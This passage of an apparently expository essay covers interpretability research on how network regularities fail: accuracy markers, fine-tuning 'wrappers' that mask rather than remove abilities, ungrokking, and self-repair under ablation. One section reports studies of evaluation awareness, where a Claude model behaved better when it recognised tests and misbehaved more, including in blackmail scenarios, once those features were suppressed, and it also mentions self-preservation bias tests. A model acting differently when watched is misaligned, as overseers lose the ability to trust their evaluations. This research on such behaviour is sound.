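A simpler measure also did well. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities is

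H = −Σ p log p

where p runs over the probabilities of all the possible next tokens. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy and loading accounted for these shares of the variation in correctness:

| Format | Numeric-circuit loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish words | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian words | 6.0% | 11.1% |

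So loading was about as good as entropy in English and clearly worse in the other two languages. It still improved the prediction in all three when combined with entropy and the other measures, and it did at least as well as probes trained on 2,000 sums in digits. But entropy is the better single measure, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why circuit overlap correlates with accuracy, or of when the correlation should fail. A user who turns to a fourth language can't know beforehand whether low loading will still mean failure. This is less of a problem for Huang and colleagues, because their algorithm specifies what the stored value should do after a swap. But both methods require running the model on the new input, so they check an answer the model is about to give or has already given and don't identify troublesome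 inputs in advance.

### Geometric markers in image models

A developer choosing between trained models may care more about which one will perform better on new inputs than about any single answer. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare this to medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease before anyone had worked out how the body processes fats. They looked for similar markers in image classifiers.

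Each image gives rise to a list of activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which we can picture as a point. All the images of one class, such as dogs, form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues measure how easy these clouds are to separate by projecting them onto fewer and fewer random dimensions. The critical number N is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary can still separate the clouds at least half of the time. It satisfies

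N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius and Ψ is their "utility", a number from 0 to 1 that is lower when the network compresses the clouds inefficiently. Clouds with lower D are easier to separate, so we might expect a low value to be a good sign.

Chou and colleagues found that networks with lower D and Ψ on the classes they were trained on did worse on new classes. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with a range of training settings. All were more than 99% accurate on the training pictures and between 88% and 95% accurate on held-back ones. To see how well a network's features suited new classes, the researchers kept the features fixed and trained only a new final classifier on top. They think the networks that did worse had specialised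 too much, keeping what separates the familiar classes and losing other information.

They then used the markers to predict how well 20 widely used classifier designs would do on nine other image collections. Each design had an older and a newer version, both trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the newer version was always more accurate on it. The markers gave a clear prediction of which version would do better in 126 comparisons, and 92 of those predictions (73%) were right. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

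However, always choosing the older version of each design would have been nearly as accurate as using the markers. It would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. In the published results, the markers pointed to the older version for 13 of the 14 designs on which they gave a result. Their whole advantage over the simpler rule comes from the other design, WideResNet, for which they correctly pointed to the newer version. But nobody would have known in advance to choose the older version, whereas the markers came from separate experiments on smaller networks.

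The markers also work for only some kinds of new pictures. When the new pictures showed the familiar classes with added noise or altered brightness, accuracy on ordinary pictures was the best predictor. The markers are also useful only for comparing networks that perform about equally well, because an untrained network has a very high effective dimension even though its features are poor. A theory of why compression harms transfer might explain these limits, but for now researchers have to find them by testing.

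### Predicting which inputs cause errors

Users can't predict from any of these markers which picture or sum a network will get wrong before they run it. To do that, researchers have to understand a mechanism well enough to work out which input should disrupt it. Biderman and colleagues give an example from biology. In 1862, Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lies at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that there was a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. He could predict an animal nobody had seen because he understood how the flower reproduces.

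In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with a production language model. They studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to track how many characters it has already written. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee's team inspected attention patterns, proposed a specific way the mechanism could fail, and tested it by constructing a "visual illusion", text that disrupts the model's counting. Because the analysis came before the error, this is better evidence for a mechanism than an explanation of errors that researchers already knew about.

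The bracket networks allow the same kind of inference in a simpler form, but it depends on having considered the right rules. A researcher who had ruled out nesting in one of the 18 first-symbol networks might have assumed that it counts brackets. She would then have predicted that it accepts both `())(` and `)()(`, but it accepts only the first, which starts with an opening bracket.

An illusion such as Gurnee and colleagues' reveals one weakness but not how many others exist. To list all the inputs on which a mechanism fails, researchers would need to know everything in the network that can interfere with it, including parts that do nothing on familiar inputs. The leftover circuit suspected by Li and colleagues would be one such part, and they would not have suspected it without trying new strings.

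## How a regularity can fail while its basis is still there

When a network that seemed to check nesting accepts a badly nested string, its nesting mechanism may be intact, blocked, gone or never there. Researchers who think the network works like the handmade one, in which an MLP flags positions where closing brackets are ahead and a later head reports the flags, can look for the flags:

| What has happened | What they would find |
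|---|---|
| The string doesn't engage the mechanism | No flags on this string, but flags on others that need them |
| Another component masks the mechanism | Flags on this string, and the right answer once they remove the other component |
| The network only mimicked nesting | No flags on any string, even those it classified correctly, and none in earlier snapshots |
| The basis has changed | No flags on any string now, but flags in an earlier snapshot |
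| The test interfered | Flags or reports that differ between the network under test and the same network in normal use |

### Inputs that don't engage the mechanism

Yavuz gave three small language models 20 questions that need two steps. To name the capital of Hamlet's country, for example, a model has to get from Hamlet to Denmark and from Denmark to Copenhagen. The models got 19 or 20 of 20 right when asked about each step separately, but only 11 or 12 when asked the combined questions. A typical mistake was to stop after the first step and answer "Denmark".

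These models can evidently get from Denmark to Copenhagen, so the most likely explanation is that the combined question doesn't trigger that step. Yavuz didn't confirm this, because the neuron experiments covered only questions the models got right. A probe for "Copenhagen" could help test it. If the probe found no trace of the city at any layer, the second step never ran. If it found the city in the middle layers but the model still answered "Denmark", something in a later layer masked it.

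A mechanism can also work normally and still give a wrong answer because the input is outside the range it can handle. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an 8-bit adder, which can represent whole numbers only up to 255. Given 200 + 100, it outputs 44, which is 300 minus 256. The adder works as it always has, but the claim that it can add any two numbers is false. For this reason, the paper defines a capability only relative to a range of inputs.

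Failures like the adder's are the easiest to predict, since anyone who knows the number of bits can list every sum that will go wrong. Nobody has found an equivalent limit for the two-step questions. Even their wording matters, since one of the models went from 12 right answers to 14 when Yavuz rephrased the questions.

### Wrappers

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on less data and with smaller changes to the weights. Developers use it to stop models from producing unwanted output, and Jain and colleagues asked whether it removes the underlying ability or only suppresses it.

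The researchers trained small transformers to count letters in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about the letter "a". They then fine-tuned the networks to count "b" instead, using strings that each had one more "b" than "a". The fine-tuned networks did badly at counting "a". But when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons from networks fine-tuned with small adjustments, accuracy on "a" recovered and accuracy on "b" fell. A linear probe could also still read the number of "a"s from the activations.

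The researchers had searched for the neurons whose removal would help most with the old task, so they could expect some improvement. But deleting a few neurons can't build a counting mechanism, so the old one must have survived. Jain and colleagues call the thin layer of changes on top of it a wrapper. The wrapper masks the old ability without removing it, much as packing keeps a cup from breaking though the cup is still fragile.

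They found something similar in language models that write simple stories. They fine-tuned these models in six ways to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. For comparison, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never trained on stories with twists. A classifier estimated how many of the new stories had one:

| Steps of retraining | Six fine-tuned models | Model that never trained on twists |
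|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12–69% | 12% |
| 30 | 44–88% | 31% |
| 300 | 50–81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75–94% | 81% |

Two of the six fine-tuned models started at 12%, so from their stories alone they seemed never to have learned about twists. After 30 steps they had reached 44% and 56%, ahead of the comparison model's 31%. The comparison model had caught up after 3,000 steps, so recovery is evidence of a surviving ability only if it is faster than learning from scratch. The other four models started at between 31% and 69%, so their fine-tuning had not properly suppressed the behaviour.

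Fine-tuning doesn't always leave the old mechanism intact. In the counting networks, larger changes to the weights could make the number of "a"s harder to read from the activations. These models are also small, so the results don't show how thin the wrappers on a large commercial model are. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can avoid prohibited output while its activations still carry much of the structure associated with the prohibited concept, so current safety tests that check only for refusals may miss that structure.

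Masked behaviour can return when something disturbs the mask. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on an apparently unrelated task. A new kind of input might also disturb the mask, and Li and colleagues suspect this happened with the first-symbol rule in some bracket networks.

Some cancelling between layers is routine. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two additions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was typically around −0.2 in five of the seven model families, while additions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.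 They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. A probe placed just after one layer may therefore detect something that the next layer is about to erase. Probing again a few layers later would show whether it lasts.

### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

The same wrapper also produced mimicry. Every fine-tuning string had one more "b" than "a", so a network could get the right number of "b"s by counting "a"s and adding one. This method correctly gives four for a string with three "a"s and four "b"s, but it also gives four for a string with three "a"s and seven "b"s, when the right answer is seven.

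Networks that had rarely trained on "b" before fine-tuning did well only while the one-letter difference held. Jain and colleagues could see the cause directly in a second set of transformers, which they had compiled from a known program. The original program attended only to "a". After fine-tuning with small adjustments, the transformers still attended to "a", although the task was now to count "b".

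The sudden failure alone doesn't show whether a working "b" counter broke or the network never had one. To find out, a researcher would check the strings that the network gets right. If changing the number of "a"s changes its answer while the number of "b"s stays the same, it was never counting "b"s. She could then predict its answer to any other string, including the size of any error. Mimicry misleads anyone who relies on the test score, but its failures can be very predictable once someone has identified the substitute.

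### Ungrokking

In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples later learns a general solution. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) predicted that this process could reverse, and then reversed it in experiments.

Their explanation starts from weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the examples + (α/2)‖θ‖²

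Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore favours whichever solution gives confident right answers with smaller weights. A memorised solution needs larger weights with each additional example, while a general solution does not, because it already gets the new examples right. So there should be a critical number of examples below which memorising needs smaller weights than generalising.

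It follows that a network with a general solution should lose it if training continues on too few examples, even though the general solution gets all of them right. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on all the sums until the networks made no errors, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. The drop was sharp and occurred at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory implies. They called this ungrokking and replicated it on nine other tasks.

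They also trained 200 new networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, a little above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up with middling accuracy on the rest. One of these got 83% right, apparently because it used a mixture of the two solutions.

Ungrokking doesn't show up in scores on the training examples, since both solutions get those right. To test whether the general solution is gone or only masked by memorised answers, a researcher could use Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, which keeps only the wave frequencies that the addition algorithm uses. If the network then gets unfamiliar sums right, the algorithm has survived. If it still fails, the basis of the regularity is gone. Both results are compatible with the theory, because training may reduce the weaker solution to nothing or leave a remnant.

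Ungrokking shows that a correct analysis of a network can become outdated after more training, even if that training adds no new examples. But it is also among the clearest cases of researchers using facts about internal mechanisms to predict a failure before anyone had observed it. They predicted when the network would lose the regularity and roughly which inputs it would then get wrong (nearly all those outside the subset).

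Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking may not transfer to larger models. They point out that sharp transitions depend on having two distinct kinds of solution with nothing in between, whereas a language model combines many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and in how fast training finds them. They also acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain grokking without weight decay.

### Ablations that provoke a repair

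A fink changes an object's disposition at the moment of the test. Ablation can have a similar effect on a network. The indirect-object circuit has backup heads that copy the right name when someone removes the usual ones, so the removal makes the usual heads seem less important than they are.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers ablate the layer. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of input they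 normally use.

Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

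Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, using the formula

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several families of models, but it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

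Part of this is a side effect of how the model scales the residual stream. Before calculating its output, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head adds. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

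Neither process involves a spare part taking over. The backup name movers do take over, but Rushing and Nanda found that they also copy names on some ordinary text with nothing ablated. The backup heads also started copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the usual name movers receive. They therefore already had the ability, but normally don't use it because the usual heads have already copied the name. This makes the comparison with finks loose, since no head gains a new disposition. The test instead changes how much the network depends on the removed head.

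Comparing the direct and total effects reveals the repair, which neither measure shows alone. A researcher who relied only on ablation might predict that the network can do without a component that produces the answer in normal use. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about this for circuit searches, because repair is usually incomplete and important heads still stand out, but they worry more about heads of borderline importance.

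Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Yavuz set twelve neurons to zero in a model answering questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Each neuron's activation was nearly the same on every question, so the model depended on their usual output, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

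### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Behavioural tests can also interfere with their own results. Anthropic described its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its most aligned yet. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to "evaluation awareness". A model has evaluation awareness when its text or activations distinguish tests from real use.

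Anthropic's experiments supported the concern. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. That fits the description of a mask, because the tendency to misbehave remained while the test-related features held it back. It also resembles a fink, because the test conditions activate those features.

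Other models haven't all responded this way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues in which a similar intervention made a model's output more like its output in real use. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied their method to a test of whether models favour their own survival. If test-related representations had been keeping the scores low, suppressing them should have raised the scores. Steering Qwen3-30B-Thinking in one direction lowered its score from 33.2% to 22.4%, and steering it in the opposite direction lowered the score to 27.0%. The scores vary a lot, but because both directions lowered the score, the disturbance from steering itself is a likely cause.

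A weak steering result doesn't rule out an effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a marker more often when the prompt presents the situation as an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while steering the activations changed the marker's frequency much less.

The model's behaviour also depends on what kind of test its reasoning describes. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) read the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a set of safety tests. The model complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. They then inserted sentences of both kinds at the start of the reasoning, and ten of the eleven insertions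 shifted compliance in the expected direction. An intervention that reduces mentions of testing in general could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which mentions it removes.

Anthropic reports that internal representations in the later Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Finding such a representation is therefore not enough to predict that a model will behave differently outside the test.

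*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two reasons why a model might behave differently in tests and in real use. The model may be sensitive to some quirk of the test prompts, which is an ordinary failure to generalise. Or it may use signs of a test to pursue different objectives in the two settings. Only the second is a reason to expect worse behaviour specifically in real use.

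A useful check is to run the same measurements on records of real use, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). If the task itself leads a model to mention being tested, the model should also do this when given the same task in real use, and the test is still representative. If something artificial about the test environment causes the mentions, the results may not carry over.

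### Whether a mask can be part of the model

A wrapper is part of the model, so it can count as a mask only if an object's own intrinsic properties can block its dispositions.

On the common view, as Ashwell describes it in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), an object lacks a disposition if something intrinsic to the object would prevent the response. There is a good reason to think so. Taking a cup out of its packing doesn't change the cup, so if it then breaks, we have learned something about that cup. But deleting fifteen neurons changes the network, so we may learn only about a different network.

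Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept intrinsic ones. She also argues that we should accept intrinsic ones if typical dispositions, such as fragility, are intrinsic. The second argument is especially awkward for her opponents, because they can't deny that typical dispositions are intrinsic without giving up their main argument against intrinsic masks, which assumes the same thing.

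Content filters make her conclusion attractive for neural networks. Harding and Sharadin say that a perfect filter on a model's output would only mask its ability to produce hate speech. Suppose a developer moves the same filter into the model, as a few extra neurons in the last layer. On the common view, the model has now lost the ability, although only the filter's location has changed. Defenders of that view can reply that the part before the filter still has the ability and the model as a whole doesn't. This is coherent, since Pemberton and Cartwright also allow a disturbance to count as part of a larger machine. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that the original part still works, and that matters most for prediction.

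The dispute affects what a developer may claim after fine-tuning. A story model might stop writing twists in response to any prompt but start again after 30 steps of retraining. On the common view, the developer can truthfully say that the ability is gone, but on Ashwell's view it may still be there behind an intrinsic mask. The two sides can agree on everything the model will do, so a developer could avoid the dispute by reporting what it took to bring the behaviour back. That information matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then retrain it or delete neurons. If users can only send prompts, what matters is whether the mask works for every prompt, including those nobody has tried.

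Ashwell's view needs a limit when people apply it to networks. With enough retraining, a network can learn almost anything, and it would be absurd to say that it had all those abilities from the start behind some mask. A reasonable limit is to count an ability as masked only if it takes little retraining to bring out, as Jain and colleagues' comparison model illustrates. After 3,000 steps, that model wrote as many twists as some of the fine-tuned models, but it had needed far more retraining than they did, so nobody would say that the ability had been masked.
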